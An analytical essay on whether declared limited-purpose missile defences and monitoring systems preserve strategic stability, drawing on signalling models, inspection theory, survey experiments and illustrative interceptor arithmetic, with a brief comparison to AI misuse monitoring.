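# Do defences and monitoring systems with a declared limited purpose preserve strategic stability?

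## Declared purpose and strategic stability

A missile defence uses sensors to track an incoming missile and interceptors to try to destroy it in flight. From 2002 until January 2025, the United States said its homeland missile defence was meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea or Iran, while Russia and China said it threatened them. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) traces the American assurances through policy documents of the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. President Trump ended these assurances with an executive order, *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he described American policy since 2002 as "only to stay ahead of rogue-nation threats" and of accidental or unauthorised launches, and ordered plans for a shield against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries".

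A scope statement is a public declaration that a system is meant only to counter a named threat, and the rival is the major power that the statement exempts. Do scope statements keep relations between nuclear powers stable? How do rivals interpret them, when they can see the hardware but not the intentions of its current owners, let alone future ones? Does the answer also apply to misuse monitoring, which means watching chips, cloud computing or AI models to detect prohibited users or harmful uses? A government can say that it monitors to catch smugglers and terrorists, but the same tools might also constrain a major developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models, or the state that backs it).

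Specialists within both Russia and the United States disagree about missile defence. Krivolapov (2025), in *U.S. Homeland Missile Defense, Great Power Competition, and Arms Control*, finds three camps among his Russian colleagues. Some expect an unchecked American defence to drive an arms race, some think it will never stop a massive Russian strike and so changes nothing, and some think it will stay limited and even improve stability. Among Americans, he finds one group that considers the defence harmless as long as it focuses on North Korea, and another that considers it stabilising only if it can also block a limited strike from Russia or China. The second group would consider a statement exempting Russia and China a mistake.

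### Striking first and building up

Heads of state invoke strategic stability more often than they define it. When Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they committed themselves to maintaining it, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) of their declaration, which neither defines the term nor mentions missile defence.

The Soviet and American governments had been more specific in June 1990. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990), from the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, they undertook to secure strategic stability through agreements that would make nuclear forces more survivable, remove incentives for a first strike and settle "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses". They also meant to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. A missile with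 ten warheads is a tempting target because an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two of his own, whereas he would need at least ten if they were spread over ten missiles.

All of this concerns the incentive to strike first. Most later writers add a second condition, arms race stability. With this addition, strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first and none has cause to build up its forces in reply to another. Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, puts both conditions into one sentence, and *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) presents the two-part definition as close to the 1990 text. Only the first part is. The two governments came closest to the second when they promised to tell each other, at the start of every year, what changes they planned in their numbers of strategic weapons. *Contemplating Strategic Stability* more accurately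 treats arms race stability as something often added to an idea that began with crises.

Acton (2013) complains in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* that people also use "strategic stability" to mean the absence of any war between nuclear-armed states, or international harmony in general. The narrow sense is the useful one here because only it separates the effect of a weapon from other sources of tension between two governments.

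Acton argues that the two incentives come from the same fear, acted on over different timescales. A state that expects an enemy to strike its weapons first can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours or days, move them within months, or build more over years. In early 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that Washington had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. Acton thinks this news was part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba. The fear does not have to be well founded, since Acton's definition covers any incentive that a state "has or perceives". Whether a scope statement preserves stability therefore depends partly on how rivals read it. If they disbelieve a true statement and arm in response, stability has still suffered.

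The incentive to build more weapons can still exist without the incentive to strike first, and vice versa. Suppose a state answers a new defence by building enough extra warheads to overwhelm it. Once it has finished, neither side gains by striking first, and the two may be about as safe in a crisis as before, but there has been an arms race. A scope statement could fail to prevent the build-up and yet do no lasting damage to crisis stability, or it could reassure planners in peacetime but have no effect in the first hours of a confrontation.

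Some strategists reject this way of thinking because they believe wars come from political quarrels, not from the properties of weapons. Acton agrees about the quarrels but replies that once one has become severe, it matters a great deal whether either side feels it must shoot first. His reply seems right, but it also limits what any scope statement could achieve, since even a perfectly credible one would remove only one path to nuclear war.

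### How a defence can threaten retaliation

A second-strike force consists of the nuclear weapons that a state expects to survive an enemy's first strike and still be deliverable. Sankaran explains that if both sides trust their second-strike forces, neither has to start a nuclear war for fear that waiting would be fatal. An enemy can shrink such a force by destroying weapons before launch or by using defences to intercept them afterwards. How much the defences matter depends on what happened before launch.

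A little arithmetic makes this plain. Let a state own *N* warheads, of which a fraction *s* survives a first strike, and let the defender have *I* interceptors and spend *k* of them on each incoming warhead. If every interception succeeds, the number of warheads that get through is

*sN* − *I*/*k*,

or zero if that is negative. Glaser and Fetter (2001), in *National Missile Defense and the Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, supply realistic values from the time when Washington was deciding whether to build: Russia wanted to keep 1,500 warheads, and the full system planned by the Clinton administration had 250 interceptors. With no first strike and one interceptor per warhead, 1,250 warheads get through and the defence hardly matters. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that a first strike has destroyed nine Russian warheads in ten. Only 150 remain, and the same 250 interceptors could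 in principle stop them all. Spend four interceptors on each warhead, which Krivolapov mentions as a possible need, and about 88 get through again.

These calculations show why a defence that looks trivial beside a rival's whole arsenal may not look trivial to the rival's planners, who count only the weapons that would survive a first strike. Acton describes the fear that interceptors would "mop up" whatever survives. The calculations are not a prediction of what would happen in a real war.

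A limited defence is one that can stop a small attack but not a full-scale attack by a major nuclear power. Whether a system is limited therefore depends on the arsenal it faces. In 2001 China had about 20 missiles able to reach the United States, each with a single warhead, and the first stage of the Clinton plan called for 100 interceptors. The planned system was large relative to China's arsenal, though small relative to Russia's. Glaser and Fetter nevertheless thought that stability was possible in principle with both countries. Russia could rely on its numbers if enough of its warheads could survive an attack, which they doubted was true at the time, and China had the money and technology to build a force that would overwhelm the defence. They worried more that the defence might expand, and about the politics of moving from one balance to another.

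### Limits by statement, by design and by binding rule

A government that does not want its defence or monitoring system to threaten a rival's second-strike force can declare that limit. It can also design the system so that it cannot threaten that force, or commit to the limit in a treaty and allow the rival to inspect.

Governments can easily revise a declared purpose. Congress wrote the distinction between rogue states and major powers into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020, as Sankaran notes, which gave it more weight than a speech, but Moscow and Beijing had no say in whether it stayed there. The order of January 2025 shows that earlier officials' assurances, even if sincere, could not bind a later president. The declared purpose has since shifted again. On 17 September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the new programme, now called Golden Dome, said that it was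 giving priority to defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). Decapitation means a surprise attack on a country's leaders, so that part of the phrase specifies a type of attack but not an attacker. Guetlein was also describing only which work would come first, with a first stage due by 2028 and a more advanced one by 2035, so his statement offers little reassurance to Russian or Chinese planners looking ten years ahead.

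A missile defence can be limited by design through the number, speed and location of its interceptors. The clearest example is an interceptor that hits a missile in its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while the engines burn. If launched from land or a ship, it must start within several hundred kilometres of the missile's launch site. Glaser and Fetter point out that such interceptors in the Sea of Japan could cover all of North Korea but could not reach missiles launched from deep inside Russia or China, which a rival can check with a map.

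Most designs offer less assurance because of their expansion potential, meaning how far and how fast their owner could enlarge them or turn them against another target. Large radars and satellites take years to build, while extra interceptors can be added more quickly. A small defence with large sensors therefore gives its owner what Glaser and Fetter call a "running start" on a larger one. Physical limits can also weaken over time. Sankaran quotes Greg Thielmann, a former State Department official, on how American officials once ridiculed Russian worries about the ship-based SM-3 interceptor and insisted that its speed and location made it unable to hit an intercontinental missile. Krivolapov writes that in November 2020 the United States tested a version of the SM-3 against a target of that class, reportedly with success, though the target carried one warhead and no decoys.

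Rivals practise worst-case planning when they size their forces against what a system might do later rather than what it can do now. Lamb and Grego (2026) argue in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* that even an ineffective defence is dangerous for this reason, because an ambitious aim and a budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars are enough to make adversaries act. This is an opinion article, and the claim needs evidence about what rivals have actually done. If the claim is correct, though, even an honest description of a system's present purpose cannot reassure rivals on its own.

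A binding rule can directly limit what states build in the future. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between Washington and Moscow restricted radars as well as interceptors because radars determine how quickly a defence can grow. But states can leave treaties, as the United States left this one in 2002, or let them lapse. New START, the 2010 agreement that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no agreed successor (Hilotin, 2026, *'No winners in nuclear war'*).

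Krivolapov thinks that governments could in theory agree on new rules for the number and location of interceptors, or on a moratorium on placing them in orbit, but he doubts that they would accept limits on the number and location of sensors. This is a difficulty because, as Glaser and Fetter's point about the running start implies, sensors do most to determine how quickly a defence can expand.

### Defence and monitoring

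An interceptor can only block attacks, though these may include attacks from a country that its declared scope exempted. A monitoring system yields information, which its holder can use for undeclared purposes. In 1955 the United States proposed "Open Skies", under which each superpower would fly reconnaissance aircraft over the other to check that no surprise attack was in preparation. According to an online encyclopedia entry, *Strategic stability*, the Soviet Union refused because the same information could help an attacker. Both the American rationale and the Soviet objection had merit.

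The sensors of a missile defence can raise the same problem. According to Krivolapov, one set of satellites in the American plans, the "custody layer", would track mobile missile launchers so that American forces could attack them before they fire. States put missiles on trucks largely so that an enemy cannot find them. These sensors would therefore endanger a second-strike force on the ground, regardless of how many of its missiles the interceptors could shoot down.

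Monitoring can also reassure, which is why the two governments planned in 1990 to verify their cuts with on-site inspection and "national technical means" (satellites and other remote sensors). Without such checks, each side would largely have to trust the other to keep to a treaty's limits. A monitoring system may therefore raise suspicion in one setting and reduce it in another, sometimes with the same equipment.

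Limits on monitoring therefore have to restrict what the system collects, in how much detail, and who receives it. Capping the number of interceptors also caps the number of warheads they can stop, but capping the number of cameras or inspectors does not control what happens to a file once someone has copied it. A check that an AI chip is in a permitted country, for instance, can reveal far less than a log of what the chip computes. The comparison with missile defence is also incomplete, because an AI developer has no second-strike force. It stands to lose secrets, access to chips or the freedom to train a model, and it is not obvious that such losses would push states towards instability in the nuclear sense.

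### What the evidence can show

A model of signalling can show that a statement carries no information if a government with hostile aims would make the same one, but not that real governments reason as the model's players do. Experiments test how people respond to such statements, though the participants are rarely responsible for a nuclear arsenal. Engineering calculations put bounds on what a system could stop, given assumptions about numbers and performance. Acton criticised the Cold War models of nuclear exchange because analysts counted what they could, such as the hardness of silos and the accuracy of missiles, and left out panic, bad advice and misperception. The same criticism applies to these engineering calculations.

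Archives are the best evidence of what leaders believed at the time, but governments open them late and selectively. For the years since 2001, the main evidence is what rivals have said and built. Rivals' statements need as much caution as American assurances, since a government that wants a new missile anyway has an incentive to blame someone else's defence. Lamb and Grego cite Putin's 2018 announcement of new delivery systems in reply to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. The announcement is good evidence of how he wanted the world to see those weapons, but weaker evidence of why Russia built them. A build-up is harder to fake than a complaint because weapons cost money, but it can have several causes at once. Writing in 2013 about China, Acton thought that worries about survivability might be an important motive, but that the available information did not allow anyone to weigh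 them against bureaucratic motives.

Case histories of monitoring can show whether governments kept to a declared purpose after they received the information, but there are few of them, and they differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of the declaration. For AI monitoring, technical tests can establish what a tool would detect or reveal, and early reactions can show what governments and companies object to. AI monitoring does not yet have a record as long as that of missile defence, which has more than twenty years of assurances, replies and deployments to compare.

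## Signalling models and the experiments that test them

A government's statement tells a rival something only if the government would have said something else had its aims been different. An American government that worried only about North Korea would say that its missile defence is not directed at Russia or China. So would one that hoped eventually to stop a Chinese retaliatory strike, because admitting that aim would give Beijing a reason to build more missiles and the time to do it. A declaration of limited purpose is therefore cheap talk, meaning a statement that carries no penalty if it is false. Quek (2021) describes the general problem in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*: people cannot credibly signal private information when others know they have a motive to misstate it.

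A government caught lying about a system's purpose may lose credibility on other matters. But that loss comes late, often falls on a different administration, and is probably small compared with the value of hiding a wider aim.

### A worked example

Suppose a rival thinks it 60% likely that the defender's aims are limited. If it hedges, for instance by building extra warheads, it loses 10. If it does not hedge and the defender has wider aims, it loses 100. Its expected loss without hedging is 0.4 × 100 = 40, so it hedges. It would stop only if it thought limited aims more than 90% likely, because its expected loss without hedging would then be below 10.

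Now the defender makes a scope statement. Since both kinds of government would make it, the rival still believes 60% and still hedges.

A binding cap on interceptors is different, because a government with wider aims would usually refuse one. It can be a costly signal, an act that a state with hidden aims would find too expensive to imitate. Let *p* be the rival's starting belief, *a* the chance that a government with limited aims accepts the cap and *b* the chance that any other government does. After an acceptance, the rival should believe in limited aims with probability

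*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

With *a* = 90% and *b* = 10%, this is 0.54/0.58, or 93%. The expected loss falls to about 7 and the rival does not hedge.

| The defender's act | Chance that a limited government does it | Chance that another government does it | Rival's belief afterwards | Expected loss without hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a scope statement | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40 |
| Accepts a cap | 90% | 10% | 93% | 7 |
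| Accepts a cap that is easier to fake | 90% | 20% | 87% | 13 |
| Accepts a cap that honest governments often refuse | 50% | 10% | 88% | 12 |

If governments with wider aims accept a cap 20% of the time (*b* = 20%), acceptance is still good evidence of limited aims, but the cap fails. Acceptance raises the rival's belief that the government's aims are limited from 60% to 87%, which is below the threshold, so the rival hedges anyway. With these costs and this starting belief, limited governments must be at least six times as likely as others to accept, so the cap stops working once *b* passes 15%. If a more suspicious rival starts below 50%, even the 90/10 cap does not bring it to the threshold.

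The stakes are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the loss from being caught unprepared were 1,000 instead of 100, the rival would need to be 99% sure before it stopped hedging. Worst-case planning can follow from ordinary arithmetic, without paranoia, when one error does far more harm than the other.

If a government refuses a cap in the 90/10 case, the rival's belief that the government has limited aims falls to 14%, though one in ten governments with limited aims also refuses.

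A cap can also work without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose every government would accept the cap, so acceptance reveals nothing about a government's aims. If the cap keeps the defence so small that a rival caught unprepared loses 20 instead of 100, the expected loss is 0.4 × 20 = 8, and the rival has no reason to hedge. This effect is more durable than a change in beliefs, because a rival that correctly judges the present government's aims still knows little about the next government's.

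### Why honest governments refuse

The last row of the table is a particular problem for missile defence. A cap low enough to reassure China could leave the United States exposed if North Korea built more missiles, so even a US government with no hostile intent towards China has a reason to refuse the cap.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that this is typical. A signal is credible because sending it would harm a dishonest sender, whether or not it harms an honest one. States that want to show they are willing to fight can often find signals that would harm only a dishonest sender. But the most prominent ways of showing peaceful intentions leave any sender more vulnerable, so honest governments also hesitate to use them, and a dishonest government that holds back does not stand out.

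He describes other obstacles that earlier models left out. A state whose power is growing may cooperate while others can still punish it and stop when they no longer can. Something similar could happen with technology, because a government that cannot yet build a large defence gives up little by accepting a cap on one, and its rivals learn little about what it will want once it can. A rival may also be unsure which issue a concession concerns. If Washington accepted a cap to save money, Beijing would learn about American budgets but not about American intentions over Taiwan.

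Missile defence also has more than one audience. The United States wants North Korea to see it as determined and well protected, and China to see it as harmless. Yoder allows that a state can signal resolve on one issue and reassurance on another at the same time, but here the United States has to send both signals with the same interceptors. His conceptual article explains why reassuring should be harder than threatening, but it does not show how often the obstacles prevent real governments from reassuring others.

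### Distinguishability

Weapons might distinguish the two kinds of government if words cannot. Robert Jervis developed this idea in a 1978 article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, which Glaser and Fetter cite as a theoretical foundation for their argument about arms races. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2021) describes a security dilemma as a situation in which states with benign intentions end up in conflict because of misplaced distrust. One state arms to protect itself, another cannot be sure of the reason and arms too, and each then has more reason to worry than before.

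Jervis thought that the severity of the security dilemma depended on whether attack is easier than defence, and on distinguishability, which is how well an observer can tell what a system is for from the system itself. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, because even peaceful states must then prepare to strike. It is mildest when defence is easier and the weapons look different, because a peaceful state can then protect itself without frightening others, and a state that buys offensive weapons reveals its intentions. If defence is easier but the weapons look alike, states can still be fairly secure without threatening each other much. If attack is easier but the weapons look different, peaceful states can at least recognise one another and have some warning of an aggressor.

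Nuclear weapons change what counts as defensive. When each side's safety depends on being able to retaliate, a missile that can survive an attack but is too inaccurate to destroy enemy silos is defensive in Jervis's sense, while a shield over one's own cities is not, because it weakens the other side's retaliation. A sincere government and an aggressive one could both want such a shield, and their shields might look the same from outside.

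Glaser and Fetter saw the American plans of 2001 in roughly this way. They argued that China could not confirm that the planned defence was meant for rogue states, and that American assurances would do little to convince it. They added that a state that wants to challenge China is more likely to build a national missile defence than one that does not, so the decision to build is evidence of hostile intent. In the worked example, suppose that half of the governments with limited aims and all other governments would build the system. When construction starts, the rival's belief in limited aims falls from 60% to 43%, and a scope statement does nothing to restore it. A system clearly larger than North Korea's missiles required would lower that belief further, because few governments with limited aims would pay for one.

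Glaser and Fetter thought Washington might later be able to prove that it was not seeking superiority. Once China had enough missiles to overwhelm the defence, Washington could decline to enlarge it, which a government bent on superiority would be unlikely to do. They expected this opportunity to be at least two decades away. China's arsenal was growing fast by the early 2020s, and the executive order of January 2025 then called for a defence against peers. Whatever the reasons for the order, a Chinese planner applying Glaser and Fetter's test would have taken it as evidence that Washington sought superiority.

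In the meantime they wanted Washington to build no more than the rogue-state threat required, and to say openly that a Chinese build-up in reply was legitimate. They saw more room for bargaining with Russia. A treaty could put interceptors and warheads under one ceiling, so the United States would have to retire a warhead for each interceptor it added. This could serve as a costly signal, because retiring warheads is a large sacrifice for a government that wants superiority but a tolerable one for a government that wants to stop a few North Korean missiles. Russia could also keep spare warheads in storage and monitor the production of American interceptors. They conceded that stored warheads carry risks, including theft and a sudden Russian expansion.

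They doubted that governments would read such measures fairly. The Chinese military was already inclined to see American policy as a plan for domination, while Americans who favoured a harder line could cite China's build-up as proof of aggression and demand a larger defence. A sincere policy of restraint might therefore provoke reactions that caused it to collapse.

The weak point in their argument is that it can fit almost any Chinese build-up. They expected China to deploy at least as many warheads as the United States had interceptors. Their reasons were China's vulnerability to a first strike, the possible expansion of the defence and a desire to hold weapons in reserve. Each is reasonable, but together they make it hard to say how large a build-up would have to be to count as evidence of another motive.

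### The case for stopping small strikes by major powers

*‘First, we will defend the homeland’* (Soofer, 2025) and *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy* (Ellis, 2025) argue that exempting Russia and China no longer suits the threats the United States faces. Soofer calls the line between rogue-state and major-power threats a "false distinction".

1. Russia or China might fire a few nuclear weapons at the United States, or threaten to, in order to make it abandon an ally.
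2. The threat of nuclear retaliation may not be enough to deter so small a strike.
3. A defence against small strikes would make them futile, and a strike large enough to overwhelm it would invite a devastating reply.
4. Such a defence would leave the large Russian and Chinese forces able to retaliate.
5. It need not start an arms race.

If all five are true, the defence makes war less likely and takes nothing from the rivals except an option for blackmail.

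The first is fairly well supported. Soofer cites the 2022 American nuclear review and a bipartisan congressional commission, which in 2023 recommended defences against coercive attacks by both countries. Glaser and Fetter had also noted that Russian analysts wanted nuclear options for controlling regional wars.

Ellis supports the second by arguing that Moscow and Beijing may think they care more about Ukraine and Taiwan than Americans do. If any response to one explosion would risk the whole country, a president might hesitate, and an attacker might count on that. Glaser and Fetter accepted the same logic for a North Korea with some weapons that could survive an American attack, so it would be odd to dismiss it for stronger states.

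The dispute is over the third. Soofer would size the defence to about 100 Russian or Chinese warheads. It could let some through, as long as an attacker doubted that a limited strike would work. Glaser and Fetter had already considered the obvious response. If Russia thought it had to do real damage to show its resolve, it could keep firing until the number of warheads it wanted got through. Soofer can reply that a strike of that size is no longer limited, since he defines a coercive limited strike as one meant "to provoke but not enrage". The disagreement therefore depends on whether a Russian leader would regard 110 launches and ten explosions as a small strike or as the beginning of a general war. Neither work has evidence on this, and there may be none available.

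Soofer wants to preserve a president's freedom of action in a crisis, but the benefit may be smaller than he hopes. Glaser and Fetter thought American leaders would not act much more boldly unless they believed the defence was almost perfect. An imperfect defence could therefore make an attacker doubt that an attack would succeed without giving the defender the confidence to act.

The fourth premise holds more easily for Russia than for China, because it depends on how many warheads would survive a first strike. It also depends on how much of the plan one counts, since Soofer would also defend American nuclear forces and command posts, fund research on interceptors in space, and combine defences against North Korea with offensive measures to stop missiles before launch. Ellis doubts that ground-based systems could ever cope with a near-peer's arsenal, even if the United States greatly expanded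 them. A Chinese planner looking at all this could not easily tell a finished defence against 100 warheads from the first stage of a defence against 1,000, so the problem of distinguishability remains even when the declared limit is higher.

For the fifth, Soofer points out that American and Russian arsenals shrank by two-thirds after the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. This shows that no immediate arms race followed, but it does not rule out an effect from the defence, since the arsenals might have shrunk further without it. Glaser and Fetter had also observed in 2001 that Russia was too weak economically for a major build-up and that much of its force was near the end of its useful life. Soofer himself calls the extent of any future reaction "unknowable".

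Ellis argues that China's build-up is out of proportion to the modest American defence, so Beijing must have other motives. This fairly challenges Glaser and Fetter, though worst-case planning could also explain the mismatch. She also argues that American restraint failed and even emboldened Beijing. That is less persuasive, because the United States could drop its restraint whenever it liked. If cheap talk does not reassure, one would expect China to build up after twenty years of it.

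On balance, the case is stronger on deterring limited strikes than on how rivals would react. It also implies that if all governments with a limited purpose make the scope statement, rivals learn nothing from hearing it repeated but can learn a good deal when a government stops making it. Washington may therefore gain little by exempting China and still lose something by withdrawing the exemption.

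### Monitoring that reveals too much

Inspection seems to offer a solution, since other states can check a state's claims instead of trusting them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why governments so seldom use it. In their model, state A watches state B, which may arm. In each round, A either makes B an offer on the matters in dispute or takes a costly action, such as attacking B or building up its own forces. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to invest in arms.

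The investment costs B an amount *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it succeeds, A finds out at once. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when B is open to monitoring. A may miss a failed attempt, but it never gets a false alarm.

Without an agreement B arms in secret, and A may respond with war or an arms race. An agreement saves them these costs. Let *S* be the saving, which A can use to reward B for complying, and let *G* be what B would gain by becoming armed. Leaving out the model's small discount for delay, B complies if

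[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward B would lose, multiplied by the chance that A finds out. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. Suppose the saving is 10, the gain from becoming armed is 80, the cost is 1 and the chance of success is 10%. Then A must detect at least 67% of failed attempts. If its satellites and spies can detect only 40%, B has to admit inspectors or there can be no agreement. If the gain from becoming armed were 40, a detection rate of 22% would be enough and A could rely on its own intelligence.

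Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspectors learned only whether B was cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough inspection, A would detect cheating as quickly as it would detect open arming without an agreement, and both sides would have saved money in the meantime.

But inspectors who search a base for banned missiles also learn where everything else is. The more they see, the better A would do in a war, until A would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the agreement. Inspections must therefore detect enough to show that B is complying, without revealing so much that A gains by breaking the agreement. If B must accept 67% detection to prove that it is complying, but A would already know enough at 55% to gain from attacking, they cannot agree on any inspection, even though both would be better off with an agreement.

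A scope statement does not solve this problem. Even if A sincerely promises that its inspectors are interested only in banned weapons, B fears that A will change its mind once it has the information. It is more useful to inspect things that are far from other secrets. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into warheads. Inspectors would visit a few large plants under the first ban but might have to visit many military bases under the second, because making warheads is small in scale and easy to disguise as conventional explosives testing. The trade-off is also milder for a country with a free press and privately owned factories than for one that hides its economy and politics as well as its weapons.

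Governments want to restrain the military uses of a technology without giving up its civilian uses, but the civilian uses make the military ones harder to detect. Warships are easy to tell from merchant ships, while a cyber weapon may closely resemble harmless software, so an agreement on cyber weapons would need much more intrusive checks. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes almost all technology as dual-use to some degree, so this difficulty is widespread.

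Coe and Vaynman test their model on the Cold War, the great powers between the world wars, and the inspections in Iraq after 1991. Between the wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without them. The powers did limit large warships, which each could count through espionage. These cases fit the model well, but Coe and Vaynman judge the severity of the trade-off between detection and exposure partly from what policymakers said about it, and a government that disliked a treaty for other reasons could easily have blamed the risk of spying. The model also treats detection and exposure as closely linked, whereas much of the skill in designing an inspection lies in separating them.

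### What people make of reassurance

In these models a rival revises its beliefs correctly, and everyone agrees on how costly a signal would be for a dishonest sender. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested whether people behave like this. They ran two survey experiments on members of the American public, set in the context of the 2015 agreement restricting Iran's nuclear programme. The people who least needed reassurance were the most likely to revise their beliefs, and costly signals drove opinions further apart.

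The worked example can show how this might happen. An optimist might start out 60% confident that a government's aims are limited, and a sceptic 30%. If both think that governments with wider aims would accept a cap 10% of the time, acceptance raises their confidence to 93% and 79%, which halves the gap between them. If the sceptic instead suspects a trick and puts that figure at 50%, acceptance raises his confidence only to 44%, and the gap grows from 30 points to about 50. Both have taken the evidence into account, but they disagree about how easy it was to fake.

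In *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) tested on both sides of the Pacific whether asking people to consider the other country's point of view makes them favour restraint. It did not always do so, and the effect depended on what people already believed. This makes sense, because someone who is sure that the other government is hostile will imagine a hostile point of view. Abbe (2026) likewise warns that the exercise can amplify a conflict. She finds that American observers tend to project their own outlook on to China, and that Chinese observers tend to see the other country as an adversary.

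Public messages can also interfere with each other. In another experiment described on the University of Hong Kong page, conducted during the US–China trade war, researchers found that some ways of presenting a retreat as a victory reduced the political damage to the Chinese government. When the United States described its own retreat in the same way, it could undermine the Chinese government's effort to calm the dispute. A US president who presented an interceptor cap to Americans as a victory might therefore make it harder for Beijing to respond in kind.

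The participants are in a very different position from the people who plan nuclear forces. Unlike an American answering survey questions about Iran, a Chinese general assessing American interceptors has intelligence reports, years of experience with the other side and a career that would suffer if he guessed wrong. It may also be his job to assume the worst. Expertise might make officials better at judging how costly a signal is, or it might make them better at justifying what they already think. We can't tell which from a survey of the public. Such surveys are more useful for measuring domestic pressure on leaders, which matters when a treaty needs votes.

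Officials also decide in groups. In a large experiment, Kertzer and his co-authors compared how groups and individuals judged an adversary's resolve. The groups started with higher estimates and revised them less in response to new information. The experiment concerned willingness to fight, so it applies to reassurance only by analogy, but it gives little reason to expect committees to be more open-minded than the public.

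*The Damocles Delusion* compares explanations of threat perception among elites and finds that their sense of Russian power is the most consistent predictor. In an experiment in the United States, rising power likewise made people feel more threatened than declining power did. The available Cold War documents in the American diplomatic record show a similar pattern, in which a sense of American strength went together with greater perceived threat from the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong. This is a correlation, and officials may have written about strength and danger together for other reasons. But if feeling powerful does make leaders more fearful, China might not feel less threatened once it had enough missiles to overwhelm an American defence, the point at which Glaser and Fetter hoped reassurance could begin.

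## Calculations of what a limited defence can stop

How many missiles China would need to overwhelm an American defence depends on how many warheads would survive an attack and how often interceptors hit. If *W* warheads survive a first strike, and the defender fires *k* of its *I* interceptors at each, every one with a chance *h* of hitting, the expected number of warheads that get through is

*W* − min(*W*, *I*/*k*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)ᵏ].

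The term min(*W*, *I*/*k*) is the number of warheads the defence can engage, and the bracket is the chance that at least one of the *k* interceptors hits.

### Three arsenals against 44 interceptors

A defence with 44 interceptors, about as many as the United States keeps in Alaska and California, can engage 11 warheads if it fires four at each. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, all four will miss one time in 16, so the defence will stop about ten of the 11. The hit rate and the numbers of warheads are illustrative.

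If North Korea fires 10 warheads, about 0.6 get through on average. About 10 get through if China has 20 warheads left after a first strike, and about 390 if Russia has 400 left. Adding 200 interceptors lowers the Chinese figure to about 1 and the Russian figure to about 343.

The formula does not depend on which country a scope statement names. Twenty warheads could be China's entire long-range force in 2001, or what remained of a force of 400 after a first strike destroyed 95% of it. If 100 warheads had survived instead, about 90 would get past the smaller defence and 43 past the larger one.

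China would need about 47 more surviving warheads to cancel the effect of the extra 200 interceptors. If only one in twenty survives a first strike, it would have to build about 940 more. It could get the same result from its existing 400 by hiding them better, so that 17% survived instead of 5%. Ellis takes the mismatch between China's build-up and the modest American defence as a sign of other motives. The arithmetic weakens that inference, because a state with vulnerable missiles may need many more of them to offset a few interceptors. It also raises the question of why such a state would not spend the money on hiding its missiles instead.

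How many warheads get through also depends on how many interceptors the defender fires at each one, which a rival cannot observe in advance. Firing four at each makes sense when a single warhead getting through would destroy a city. But against 20 warheads, spreading the same 44 interceptors evenly, two or three to each, would let through 4.5 on average, fewer than half as many as firing four at each.

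Even against the declared threat, the example defence is mediocre, with only a 52% chance of stopping all 10 North Korean warheads. *Keeping National Missile Defense in Perspective* (Wilkening, 2002) suggested a standard of an 80% chance of stopping every warhead in an attack of fewer than ten. With four shots at each of nine warheads, meeting that standard requires a hit rate of about 60%. Three of five flight tests (60%) had succeeded when Wilkening wrote, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 15% to 95%.

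If each interceptor has a 15% chance of destroying its target, about 5 of the 10 North Korean warheads would get through. At 95%, even if the defence fired only two interceptors at each of the 20 Chinese warheads, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that any got through. American officials who want to be sure of protection have to plan with the low figure, while Chinese officials who want to be sure of retaliation have to plan with the high one, so they can honestly disagree about the same defence.

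Wilkening wanted the United States to deploy no more than about 20 interceptors, enough to stop a few missiles from a new nuclear state and too few to threaten China. In the example, 20 interceptors let through about 15 of the 20 Chinese warheads, but also 5 of North Korea's 10. His cap would have reassured Beijing only while the North Korean force stayed very small.

### Decoys, shared flaws and second looks

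The calculation so far assumes that the defence can recognise a warhead, that interceptors fail independently of one another, and that the defence fires all four shots at once. The table gives the expected number of warheads that get through when each assumption changes.

| Assumption | 10 North Korean, 44 interceptors | 20 Chinese, 44 interceptors | 20 Chinese, 244 interceptors | 400 Russian, 44 interceptors | 400 Russian, 244 interceptors |
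|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 0.6 | 9.7 | 1.3 | 390 | 343 |
| Four convincing decoys with each warhead | 7.9 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 398 | 389 |
| One chance in five that a shared flaw defeats every shot | 2.2 | 11.4 | 4.3 | 391 | 352 |
| One shot at a time, up to four, stopping after a hit | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 378 | 278 |

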